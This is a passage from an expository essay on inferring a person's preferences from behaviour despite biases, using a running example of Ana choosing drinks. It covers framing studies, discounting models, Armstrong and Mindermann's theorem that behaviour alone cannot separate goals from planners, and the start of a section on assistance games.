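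Now suppose that Ana reads the whole menu from top to bottom and orders the first drink that is good enough, which for her means tea or coffee. If the café has neither, she picks the better of the other two. When the menu has both, she orders whichever is listed first, as if she preferred it. Someone who really preferred coffee to tea, but was otherwise like Ana, would order the same drinks from every menu. The assistant can learn from her orders that she likes both better than cocoa, and cocoa better than water, but no menu can show it whether she prefers tea or coffee. That is the only thing it needs to know to choose the order in which to list them.

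Benkert and Netzer trace this failure to a property they call frame cancellation:

$$d(d(\succ, f_1), f_2) = d(\succ, f_2).$$

It means that a new frame wipes out the effect of the old one. If someone's true ranking were the one Ana acts on under $f_1$, they would behave exactly as she does under every frame. The observer therefore can't rule out that $f_1$ causes no mistakes. The same is true of any other frame, so the observer can never show that one frame is worse than another. People who always take the default also have this property.

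In both cases Ana often orders something near the top of the menu, in one because she hasn't seen the other drinks and in the other because she is easily satisfied. Benkert and Netzer suggest that evidence about how people decide, such as eye tracking or browsing records, can support one model over another. In the café, the assistant could watch whether she turns the menu over.

What the assistant can learn about a person's preferences depends on which models of her bias it considers possible. Suppose Ana orders tea from a printed menu and coffee from a chalkboard. If printed menus show people's true preferences and chalkboards reverse them, she wants tea. If it is the other way round, she wants coffee. An assistant that assumed either model could infer her preference, but one that considers both possible learns nothing about it from her orders. Adding a third model, in which the type of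 menu doesn't affect her, does no harm, because she would then have ordered the same drink both times. An observer with no theory of mistakes can't tell which menu better reveals her preference.

Even when a model makes preferences identifiable, learning them may take too long. Benkert and Netzer show that with $m$ options, finding the best frame takes at most $m! - 1$ observations of different frames, and that some models require that many. This maximum is 23 for four drinks and more than 3.6 million for ten.

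### People whose choices don't change

Goldin and Reck rely less on theory and use data from more people. They consider choices between two options under two frames, with each person seeing only one frame. In their example, 40% of a website's customers let the company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. Goldin and Reck ask how many of the customers want to share their data.

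Their answer depends on four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
- Which frame a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as it would be if the company assigned frames at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody shares only when sharing isn't the default.

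Under these assumptions, the 40% who opt in would also have shared under the other policy, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused under the other one. So 75% of customers are consistent, and the share of them who prefer to share their data is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} = 0.53.$$

The result doesn't show what the other 25% want. Between 40% and 65% of all customers want to share, depending on how many of that 25% do. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. Most people could even choose one option under both frames while most prefer the other.

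Goldin and Reck apply this to a company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to opt in and 85.9% when they had to opt out. That makes 63.2% of employees consistent, and 77.7% of those prefer to enrol. What the data imply about everyone else depends on what the researcher adds:

| Assumption about inconsistent employees | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees |
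|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, people follow the default when they have little to gain by switching | 56% | 69% |

The second row is doubtful because groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to enrol. The third row corrects for this, but only using characteristics the researchers could see. The fourth row treats the remaining inconsistency as depending on how much each person stands to gain or lose.

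Another way to learn about the inconsistent group is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Suppose the website makes its privacy form simpler. In Goldin and Reck's made-up figures, 45% now consistently opt in and 50% consistently opt out, so the consistent share rises from 75% to 95%. Of the people who became consistent, only 25% want to share their data, compared with 53% of those who were consistent before, so assuming that the two groups want the same thing would have been a mistake.

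An assistant with one user, Ana, can show her both frames, although Goldin and Reck warn that seeing the first may affect how she responds to the second. If Ana makes the same choice under both, the third assumption implies that she prefers what she chose. If she switches, her two choices don't show which option she wants, but the assistant can use what it knows about other people as a prior.

### Frames that change what people know

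A change of wording can also alter beliefs. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which one lottery was better than another for anyone who prefers more money to less. All 88 people who saw the outcomes listed in matching rows chose the better lottery. When the experimenters hid the comparison by combining some of the rows, 58% of 124 people chose the worse lottery. They had misread the lotteries, so an assistant could help them by explaining the comparison.

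Caplin and Martin look for the frame that leaves people better informed, without assuming what they want. In their invented example, people choose between a cheap and an expensive health plan. About half the time, the expensive plan also gives better access to doctors.

| Share choosing the cheap plan | Same access to doctors | Expensive plan has better access |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 80% | 20% |
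| Plain wording | 90% | 70% |

An observer could reproduce the plain-wording figures from the choices made under the usual wording by randomly switching 63% of the expensive choices to cheap and 3% of the cheap ones to expensive, without looking at the access to doctors. Random changes can't add information, so people chose with better information under the usual wording. Someone who thinks that the cheap plan is always best would still favour the plain wording.

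The observer can make this comparison without knowing how much anyone values access to doctors, but it works only if people choose the best plan given what they have understood. If the plain wording also leads them to choose the cheap plan out of habit, the comparison no longer measures only the effect of information.

### Which bias is it?

Goldin and Reck's third assumption fails if a person makes the same mistake under both frames. Suppose Ana can have \$9 today or \$10 in a week, and takes the \$9 whichever is the default. She may just be impatient. Or she may be *present-biased*, meaning that she gives extra weight to whatever she can have immediately, and would prefer to wait for the \$10 if both payments were further in the future. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the dates, but not by changing the default.

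Economists have several models of how people discount delayed rewards. In the exponential model, each week of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, here 0.8. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, any delay at all multiplies it by 0.84, and each week by a further 0.95. In the hyperbolic model, a reward $t$ weeks away keeps $1/(1+0.25t)$ of its value. With these numbers, all three value a reward one week away at about 80% of the same reward today, but they predict different answers to later choices:

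| Choice | Exponential | Quasi-hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$9 today or \$10 in 1 week | \$9 | \$9 | \$9 |
| \$9 in 1 week or \$10 in 2 weeks | \$9 | \$10 | \$9 |
| \$9 in 10 weeks or \$10 in 11 weeks | \$9 | \$10 | \$10 |

If Ana never makes a mistake, the last two questions identify the model and the first adds nothing. In practice the discount factors are unknown too, so the useful amounts and dates depend on her earlier answers. Adaptive experiments therefore maintain probabilities for the models and their parameters, and choose each question by a score such as information gain. Cavagnaro, Aranovich and colleagues (2016) designed one in *On the Functional Form of Temporal Discounting* because researchers still disagreed about which model describes people best. They compared it with several non-adaptive designs in simulation, then ran it with human participants.

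A risky choice can also reflect either a preference or a bias. Suppose Ana prefers a certain \$30 to an 80% chance of \$45. She may value extra money less the more she has, or she may give too much weight to certainty. The assistant can divide both probabilities by four and ask her to choose between a 25% chance of \$30 and a 20% chance of \$45. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose the \$30 again however she values money, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. If she switches to the \$45, the value she places on money can't explain both choices.

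*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), by Ray, Golovin, Krause and Camerer, uses the edge-cutting score of Golovin and colleagues in an experiment on six theories of risky choice. For each theory, the program groups the predicted answers and versions of them that contain slips into one class, so it doesn't use questions to find out exactly where someone slipped.

One planner is unlikely to describe everyone. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (2024) compared three models of how people make a series of choices and learn from the results. In the optimised experiments, the three models best described 62, 75 and 29 of the 166 participants. These experiments also tended to leave less uncertainty than the standard designs about which model best described each person.

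Even with the right model, the assistant still can't tell which part of it describes a mistake. If Ana fits the quasi-hyperbolic model, the assistant can predict that she will take \$9 today but wait for \$10 when both dates are far off. Goldin and Reck point out that one can judge what is good for such a person by either her short-term or her long-term view. Economists who choose the long-term view treat the extra weight on today as a bias. That is a judgement about Ana's interests, and the model predicts the same choices whichever view they take.

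### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

If an assistant has no list of biases to compare, it can try to learn the planner from tasks in which it knows the reward, as Reddy and colleagues did for false beliefs about a game's physics. Suppose Ana has seen what is in both drawers. The assistant asks her to fetch tea for a guest, sometimes for 1 point and sometimes for 2. The tea is in the right drawer, and her habit adds $k$ points to the value of going left. Under the softmax rule, the log of her odds of going left is $\beta(k-1)$ in the first task and $\beta(k-2)$ in the second.

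She goes left 90% of the time for 1 point and 50% of the time for 2 points, which gives

$$\beta(k-1) = 2.2, \qquad \beta(k-2) = 0.$$

So $k = 2$ and $\beta = 2.2$. When she makes a drink for herself, she goes left 90% of the time. If $w$ is how much more she values tea than coffee, then $2.2(2 - w) = 2.2$, so $w = 1$ and she wants tea.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn planners without specifying the bias in advance. They represented the planner as a neural network and trained it to fit a demonstrator's behaviour. In one version, they learned the planner from tasks with known rewards and then used it to infer unknown ones. In another, they had no known rewards and instead assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

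Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the harm from this far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases.

Better planning networks than those of 2019 would reduce that accuracy problem. They would still need known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate planners from rewards. In Ana's case, assuming near-optimality would favour the wrong explanation, a taste for coffee, because that explanation doesn't require a habit.

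### How the assumptions can fail

| Method | What it assumes | How this could be false for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing frames | The frame doesn't affect which option is better for her | The café lists the freshest drink first |
| Working back from a model of mistakes | The model describes how she chooses | She turns the menu over only when she isn't in a hurry |
| Trusting consistent choices | She prefers what she chooses under both frames | She wrongly thinks that the café's coffee is instant, so she avoids it on every menu |
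| Comparing models of delay | The extra weight on today is a bias | She has a bill to pay today and needs the \$9 now |
| Learning from known tasks | Her bias is the same in other tasks | She pays more attention when she is serving a guest |
| Assuming near-optimality | Her mistakes are small | She has reached for the left drawer for twenty years |

Defaults are a common case of the first problem. An employee may enrol in a pension because she takes the default as her employer's advice, so the default has changed her beliefs as well as her behaviour. Goldin and Reck think this unlikely at the company they studied. Automatically enrolled employees started at a default contribution rate of 3% of salary. If employees had taken that rate as advice, those who weren't automatically enrolled should have moved towards it too, but they didn't.

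If Ana's habit disappears when she serves a guest, the known tasks can make the assistant confidently wrong. She would go left 10% of the time for 1 point and about 1% of the time for 2 points. The assistant would correctly infer that she has no habit in those tasks, then wrongly conclude from what she does on her own mornings that she wants coffee. To check, it could have her make a drink for herself in the strange kitchen.

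Studies of delayed rewards suggest that a person's results can be consistent on one test but differ on another. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn and colleagues, 2020) reports that when people repeated an adaptive test, their two estimated discount rates correlated at 0.95 or higher. But Konstantinidis (2023) reports generally low correlations between estimates for the same person from different sets of choices. Poor measurement may be part of the reason, since recovery of known parameters also varied considerably with the model and the choice of questions. An assistant that measures a bias should use tasks close to the ones it will help with, and repeat the measurement in at least one other kind of task before relying on it elsewhere.

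## Explanations that no query can separate

Under H3, Ana wants tea, knows that it is in the right drawer, and opens the left one out of habit. Under a fourth explanation, H4, she wants tea, knows where it is, and opens the left drawer because she likes opening it. Tea is still worth 1 point more to her than coffee, but the familiar reach to the left is worth 2 points. Under H3, the planner also adds 2 points in favour of the left drawer, but they are not worth anything to her.

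Both explanations lead to the same formula for her choices:

$$P(a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,Q(s,a)+k(s,a)\,]\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the drink she expects, and $k$ is 2 for the left drawer in her own kitchen and 0 for everything else. $k$ is part of the planner in H3 and part of the goal in H4. Her actions depend only on $Q + k$, so both explanations predict the same actions whether the assistant watches her, swaps the drinks, tells her where the tea is, or offers her points to fetch tea for a guest.

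Two of the earlier queries do separate a habit from a plain liking for the drawer. One is a pause before she reaches, and the other is asking whether she would still open the drawer if it had no tea in it. But a slightly different liking matches the habit on these as well. Suppose that what she enjoys is reaching for a drink without having to think, and that she has never noticed enjoying it:

| Query | H3: habit | Likes the left drawer | Likes reaching without thinking, hasn't noticed |
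|---|---|---|---|
| Watch her, swap the drinks, or tell her where the tea is | left | left | left |
| Strange kitchen with glass-fronted drawers | tea | tea | tea |
| Have her stop and think | right | left | right |
| "Would you still open it without tea inside?" | "no" | "yes" | "no" |

A pause now spoils the pleasure, and she can't report a pleasure that she hasn't noticed. From here on, H4 means this last version.

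H3 and H4 call for different help. Suppose the assistant can fit a catch to the left drawer, which would send Ana to the right one. Under H3 she gains 1 point, because she gets tea instead of coffee. Under H4 she gains the same point but loses the 2 points she got from the reach, so the catch leaves her worse off. The assistant therefore needs to tell H3 from H4 if it can only fit the catch or leave the kitchen alone. It doesn't need to if it can move the tea to the left drawer, because that would gain her a point under either explanation.

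### Any goal fits any behaviour

H4 took some tailoring, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this kind of tailoring always succeeds. They assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and so can't learn anything from further watching. Their planner includes the person's beliefs and can be any function $p$ from reward functions to policies. They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R) = \pi$.

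To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

Behaviour hardly restricts the planner either. If a planner can produce $\pi$ at all, then by definition some reward function makes it do so.

The planner in the proof belongs to one of three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann build directly from the policy. For an example with two states, ignore slips and suppose that Ana opens the left drawer at home and the right drawer in the strange kitchen. These are the rewards that each pair gives to her possible actions:

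| Planner | Home, left | Home, right | Strange, left | Strange, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: left at home and right in the strange kitchen, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three pairs produce exactly Ana's behavior. In the first, she wants nothing, so an assistant could do anything. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she already does, so the assistant should never interfere. In the third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option, so the assistant should stop her every time.

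The same reversal works on sensible explanations. If the negative of a planner $p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then applying $-p$ to $-R$ gives $p(R)$, the original policy. If the original explanation is that Ana wants tea and chooses fairly well, the reversed one is that she wants coffee and chooses badly. For one-step softmax choices, reversing the planner amounts to making $\beta$ negative, and the policy stays the same because $(-\beta)(-Q) = \beta Q$.

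### How costly a wrong guess can be

An assistant that can't tell which goal is right might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2017) shows limits on how well this can work for agents that see a distorted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, whose behaviour is a distorted sign of what they want.

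Regret is again the value that a policy loses compared with the best one. If every reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then for any policy the assistant follows,

$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

To see why, suppose the reward function is the one with the widest gap between the best achievable total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. The assistant's policy earns some total $V$ in between, so its regret is $M - V$. Negating every reward makes the best achievable total $-m$ and the policy's total $-V$, so its regret becomes $V - m$. The two regrets add to $M - m$, the largest regret possible, so at least one is half of that or more.

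For example, suppose the right drink is worth 1 to Ana and the wrong one −1, and the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always serves tea, its regret is 0 or 2. If it flips a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever drink is right, half the maximum.

This is a worst case, which gives full weight to the possibility that Ana hates everything she does. An assistant that thought this very unlikely would expect to lose much less, but it would need a reason to think so, and the theorem shows that her behaviour alone can't provide one.

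### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A simplicity prior gives less probability to pairs with longer programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate pairs consist of the policy plus a few fixed instructions, such as "reward 1 for whatever the policy does", so their length is within a small constant of the shortest pair's. Reversing any pair adds only two minus signs.

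The argument still requires that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as an account of Ana's wants and biases, be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think it is. An account of human bias has to include a great many details, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as irrational. And despite a long search, nobody has found a simple method for inferring wants from behaviour.

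They label this part a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest. These reasons suggest that the sensible pair is long, but the conclusion follows only if it is longer than the shortest program for the policy. If people's actions come from something like a planner working on a set of wants, then that pair might be the shortest way to write down what they do. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain it, so they would be slightly longer. A similar argument would also seem to rule out using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, where "the laws list everything that happens" fits all the data too.

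Even then, simplicity might not favour the sensible pair by much. If the reversed pair takes ten more bits, a prior that halves with each bit makes it about a thousand times less likely, but if both pairs take the same number of bits, they are equally likely. The difference in length depends on the programming language, since one language may have a short command for "pick the highest" and another for "pick the lowest". For any two languages, the complexities differ by at most a constant, but some pairs of languages make that constant as large as we like. We could even choose a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair, though we would have to know that pair first.

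H3 and H4 differ only in whether the program lists the 2 points under "planner" or "reward", so they are almost the same length. H3 is shorter if the language has a shorter word for "habit" than for "enjoys", and H4 is shorter if the reverse is true.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate pairs still score well when the measure includes running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but it would allow mixtures, such as one in which Ana is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the other half.

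### Designing more experiments

The assistant could use Amin and Singh's button machine to work out how much Ana values each of four drinks because it knew that she chose optimally. But the machine would record the same six choices if she always picked the option she liked least and valued tea at 0, coffee at 0.4, cocoa at 0.7 and water at 1, the reverse of what the assistant infers. The assistant would find no contradiction however many more machines it built.

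The theorem covers all of these experiments. We can treat each combination of environment and state, together with everything the assistant has said or shown so far, as one state in a larger world. Ana's responses to every possible query form a single policy in that world. The planner that returns this policy for every reward is compatible with any goal, and the three degenerate pairs carry over unchanged. Here, "optimal in every environment" is a claim about the planner, which is why Amin and Singh had to assume it.

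The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The only task left is to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of the person makes better predictions, but it doesn't show which of their actions are mistakes. An assistant meant to make better decisions than the person needs to know which actions are mistakes.

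In practice, a further experiment often seems to settle the matter. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses an auction to explain why. A bidder values his preferred kind of chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each auction, the announcer mentions either 60, which raises his bid by €10, or 0, which lowers it by €10. We would call this an anchoring bias. But an unbiased bidder would make the same bids if he enjoyed naming prices close to numbers he had just heard and that enjoyment was worth €10 to him.

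We can't even tell from the bids which chocolate someone prefers. Suppose a person prefers dark chocolate but bids €10 more for anything described as "sweet" and €10 less for anything described as "sour". They will bid like someone who prefers milk chocolate. Armstrong lists six combinations of bias and preference that produce the same bids. Picking one takes about 2.6 bits of information, none of which can come from the bids.

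Suppose the announcer now lets the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching numbers should choose 0, since he can then enjoy making a low bid. A biased bidder might choose the amount he was going to bid anyway, or pick at random. If the bidder does either of these, we can keep the "enjoyment" explanation only by adding another odd reward for choosing numbers that way, and most people would give up on it. Armstrong answers that the explanation looks contrived because we already assume a good deal about people, for instance that they want more money and consider the announced number irrelevant. These assumptions are reasonable, but we didn't learn them from the bids.

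H4 went through the same repairs. When a pause and a question threatened it, we changed what Ana enjoyed and what she had noticed.

### Words, response times and brain scans

An assistant can record more than actions. Suppose it asks Ana whether she enjoys reaching for the left drawer, times the reach, and scans her brain while she does it. Each measurement can change its opinion, but only through an assumption that links the measurement to a goal, a belief or a habit:

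| Evidence | Natural reading | How the other explanation fits it |
|---|---|---|
| She says she doesn't enjoy the reach | H3 | She hasn't noticed that she enjoys it |
| She says she does enjoy it | H4 | She is making up a reason for a habit |
| She reaches very quickly | H3 | People also act quickly when they strongly prefer one option |
| A brain area that usually responds to pleasant things is active | H4 | The area is responding to the drink she expects |

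The theorem also applies to this evidence. Even if the planner's output includes words, times and scans as well as actions, one planner can still produce all of them whatever the reward is.

A "no" is still strong evidence for H3 if the assistant has good grounds for thinking that people usually notice what they enjoy. But to test how often people notice, researchers need another way to tell when someone enjoys something, and that method will have its own assumptions.

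### Limiting the planners

The most common reply to the theorem is to consider only some planners. If softmax is the only planner allowed, the degenerate pairs disappear and the reward is fixed up to the shifts that Cao and colleagues describe. In Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues' *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), the planners search only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets an observer recognise a person's goal even when the person is failing to reach it.

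However, a good fit doesn't show that the list of planners is right. The softmax model fits any policy that gives every action some probability. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, it therefore returns a well-defined reward even for someone who doesn't choose according to that model, but that reward may not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

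The assistant's conclusion about Ana depends on which restriction it uses. If the only planner it allows is softmax, it has to put the 2 points into the reward, so it concludes that she likes the reach. If it allows planners with habits but only rewards that depend on the drink, it concludes that she has a habit. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. If it allows both habits and rewards for the reach, it again can't tell the two explanations apart.

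In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose Ana tries different cafés, and judges 90% of good cups to be good but also half of the bad ones. A café where half the cups are good will look 70% good to her. Biechy and colleagues prove that she makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased person whose cafés really are as good as Ana's seem to her. No method that uses only the choices can reliably do better than guessing which of the two people made them.

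Their remedy is to make an option fail several times in a row. This works for confirmation bias, in which a user who already trusts the option tends to see its failures as successes. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of failures can make the observer's chance of error as small as desired. But if Ana's only bias is that she overlooks some good cups, the test can't detect it, because she registers a forced bad cup exactly as an unbiased person would.

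The test also assumes that the user cares only about success. Someone who goes to a café for the company would stay through a run of bad coffee, and the observer would call them biased. This is the difference between H3 and H4 again, and the forced failures don't distinguish the two.

Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards runs into the same difficulty, although *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) presents it as a way around the theorem. When Ana fetches tea for a guest, the assistant knows how many points it has offered her but not whether she also gets pleasure from the reach. Her reaches to the left show a habit worth 2 points only if the points are her whole reward. Otherwise, a pleasure worth 2 points fits them just as well. The assistant has to assume that H4 is false to treat the reward as known.

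Some predictions don't depend on which explanation is correct. Rawat and Rust describe work showing that data can determine what people would do after certain changes even when it can't determine their rewards and beliefs. H3 and H4 both predict that a catch would send Ana to the right drawer. They differ on whether this is good for her, and predicting what she will do can't settle that.

### Assuming something about what is good for her

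Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what a person is likely to value or what counts as a mistake. These can't be learned from observation. One example is that an irrelevant number doesn't change how much someone wants chocolate. For Ana, the assumption might be that she doesn't care which drawer her drink comes from. That selects H3, which is the wrong answer if H4 is true.

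A less specific assumption is that what people choose after trying both options is better for them. The assistant could fit the catch for a week, remove it for a week, and ask Ana which she prefers. If she wants to keep the catch, someone who favours H4 can object that she doesn't know what she is missing. If she wants it gone, someone who favours H3 can object that she is slipping back into her habit. The assumption rules out both objections. It is easier to defend than a rule written to get a particular answer, because it applies to many situations besides drawers and gives Ana the final say.

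In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong says that ideally we would add as few assumptions as possible. He suggests that an AI which already understood human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would come closer than other approaches.

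Armstrong's research agenda uses a person's statements that one thing is better than another, together with the picture of the world the person had in mind. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes how the agenda sorts these statements by level, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones, and combines them from the top down. Ana might say that she prefers tea to coffee and that she would like to be less absent-minded. Both statements favour H3. But she would say the same things under H4, because she hasn't noticed the pleasure, so the procedure would miss it.

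### Using people's judgement of each other

People often agree when they judge what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. An assistant could try to learn these assumptions from people's judgements.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes the preference stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. In the intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and desires because that helps us predict it. In the preference stance, we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, and accurate predictions don't show that we have attributed the right ones.

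If an assistant described Ana to a hundred people, most would probably say that she had a habit. This is some evidence, since people know from their own lives how common habits and small unnoticed pleasures are. But they would say the same if H4 were true of her, because the description would be the same. The assistant can learn from their judgements how likely each explanation is in general, but not which one holds for Ana.

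People also don't always agree on how to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that learns from such judgements has to decide whose to use, and whether to ask people before or after they hear the argument.

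### Looking inside

The theorem treats the person as a box with inputs and outputs, and two boxes with the same outputs may work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand in which Alice has very strong cards and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think she will probably win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think she will lose because his confident manner suggests it. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the program behind it would know whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

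This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. *Learning human preferences*, also by Armstrong, separates three levels of access. *Black-box* access gives inputs and outputs, *white-box* access gives the mechanism without labels, and *structured white-box* access adds labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and several sets of labels can fit the same mechanism. We could swap the labels on two modules, or we could shrink both modules to wires and label everything else "action selector". The second change gives the indifferent planner again.

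The more we assume about what the labels mean, the fewer ways there are to assign them. One such assumption is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. One commenter on the post thought that simplicity might rule out more assignments than Armstrong allows, because programs with reusable modules are shorter. When two hockey teams switch ends, it's easier to describe what happens if we keep what each team wants separate from how it plays. Armstrong replied that the modules that make a program shortest may not be the ones that separate preferences from everything else, and that this should be studied empirically.

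Another commenter wondered whether "preferences" might be something onlookers work out from many parts of the mechanism, rather than a part of it. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has an example of this kind. A machine's complete program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to press another. It may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides it. It may want to press the second, and the switch lets it do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. A critic objected that this machine is simpler than a thermostat and so shows little about people. It does show that having the complete program isn't always enough to tell what a machine wants.

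Suppose a scan of unlimited detail finds the circuit in Ana's brain that adds 2 points to the left drawer. If the circuit feeds into whatever makes her feel content after drinking tea, most people would call it a liking. If it only triggers her arm movement, they would call it a habit. This is the first evidence that could separate H3 from H4 without relying on what she does or says, and to use it we need only assume that what is good for her has to do with contentment. But the circuit might do some of both. Christiano warns that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what people want "wasn't well defined" instead of answering it.

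### What each query leaves open

Some of the assumptions in this table are strong. Rawat and Rust describe the first one, rational expectations, this way. It assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

| Query | Explanations it can leave equivalent | Assumption or evidence that would split them |
|---|---|---|
| Watching in one environment | Wants tea and is mistaken, or wants coffee and isn't | Her beliefs match the true probabilities |
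| Watching in many environments | A goal, or its reverse with a planner that picks the worst option | She usually picks what is better for her |
| Tasks with set rewards | A false belief or a habit, or a private goal | The set reward is all she cares about in the task |
| Giving information | Wants coffee, or wants tea and ignores the message | She believes the message, and it doesn't change what she wants |
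| Bets | Any beliefs and prize values with the same products | The prize is worth the same in every state, or she has no stake in a suitable proxy |
| Changing the frame | Prefers the first drink listed, or takes the first that is good enough | A model of how the frame misleads her |
| Questions in words | A habit, or a pleasure she hasn't noticed | She answers sincerely and knows what she enjoys |
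| Response times and brain scans | A habit, or a liking that produces the same signals | A known link between the signal and liking |
| All of these together | Every goal, each with a planner to match | A normative assumption about what is good for her |

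## Asking while helping: assistance games

An assistant that has settled on its assumptions about Ana still has to decide each morning whether to ask her something or just make her a drink. The scores for choosing queries treat asking as a separate stage, with a penalty measured in bits or minutes. In an *assistance game*, there is no separate stage for asking, and the person and the assistant act in the same world and share one reward. Only the person knows the reward at the start, so the assistant has to learn it while it works.

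The idea goes back to research on hidden goals from 2014 and to *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2016. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, use a version in which each player may see only part of the world. It has these parts:

- the states $s$ of the world
- a parameter $\theta$ that fixes what the person wants, and that only the person knows
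- a reward $R(s,x,a;\theta)$ for the person's action $x$ and the assistant's action $a$
- dynamics $T(s'\mid s,x,a)$
- the probabilities of what each player observes after each step
- a starting distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$

Each player's policy picks the next action from everything that player has seen and done so far, and both aim at the same total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,x_t,a_t;\theta)\Big].$$

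A policy is a *best response* if no other policy earns more alongside the other player's policy. An *optimal pair* earns the most that any two policies can earn together. Finding an optimal pair is intractable in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a simpler case in which $\theta$ is the only thing hidden. The assistant can then reduce everything it has seen to a probability distribution over $\theta$, though planning with that distribution is still slow.

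A question needs no special rule in this game. It is an action that leaves the drinks alone, takes a little of Ana's time, and draws a response that depends on $\theta$. Let $b$ be the assistant's current probabilities, $b_y$ its probabilities after answer $y$, and $V(b)$ the expected reward from the best it can do from then on. If asking costs $c$, it pays when

$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) > c.$$

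This is the value of information again, except that $V$ includes later questions as well as later help. A question that only prepares for the next one therefore no longer has zero value.

### When to stop asking

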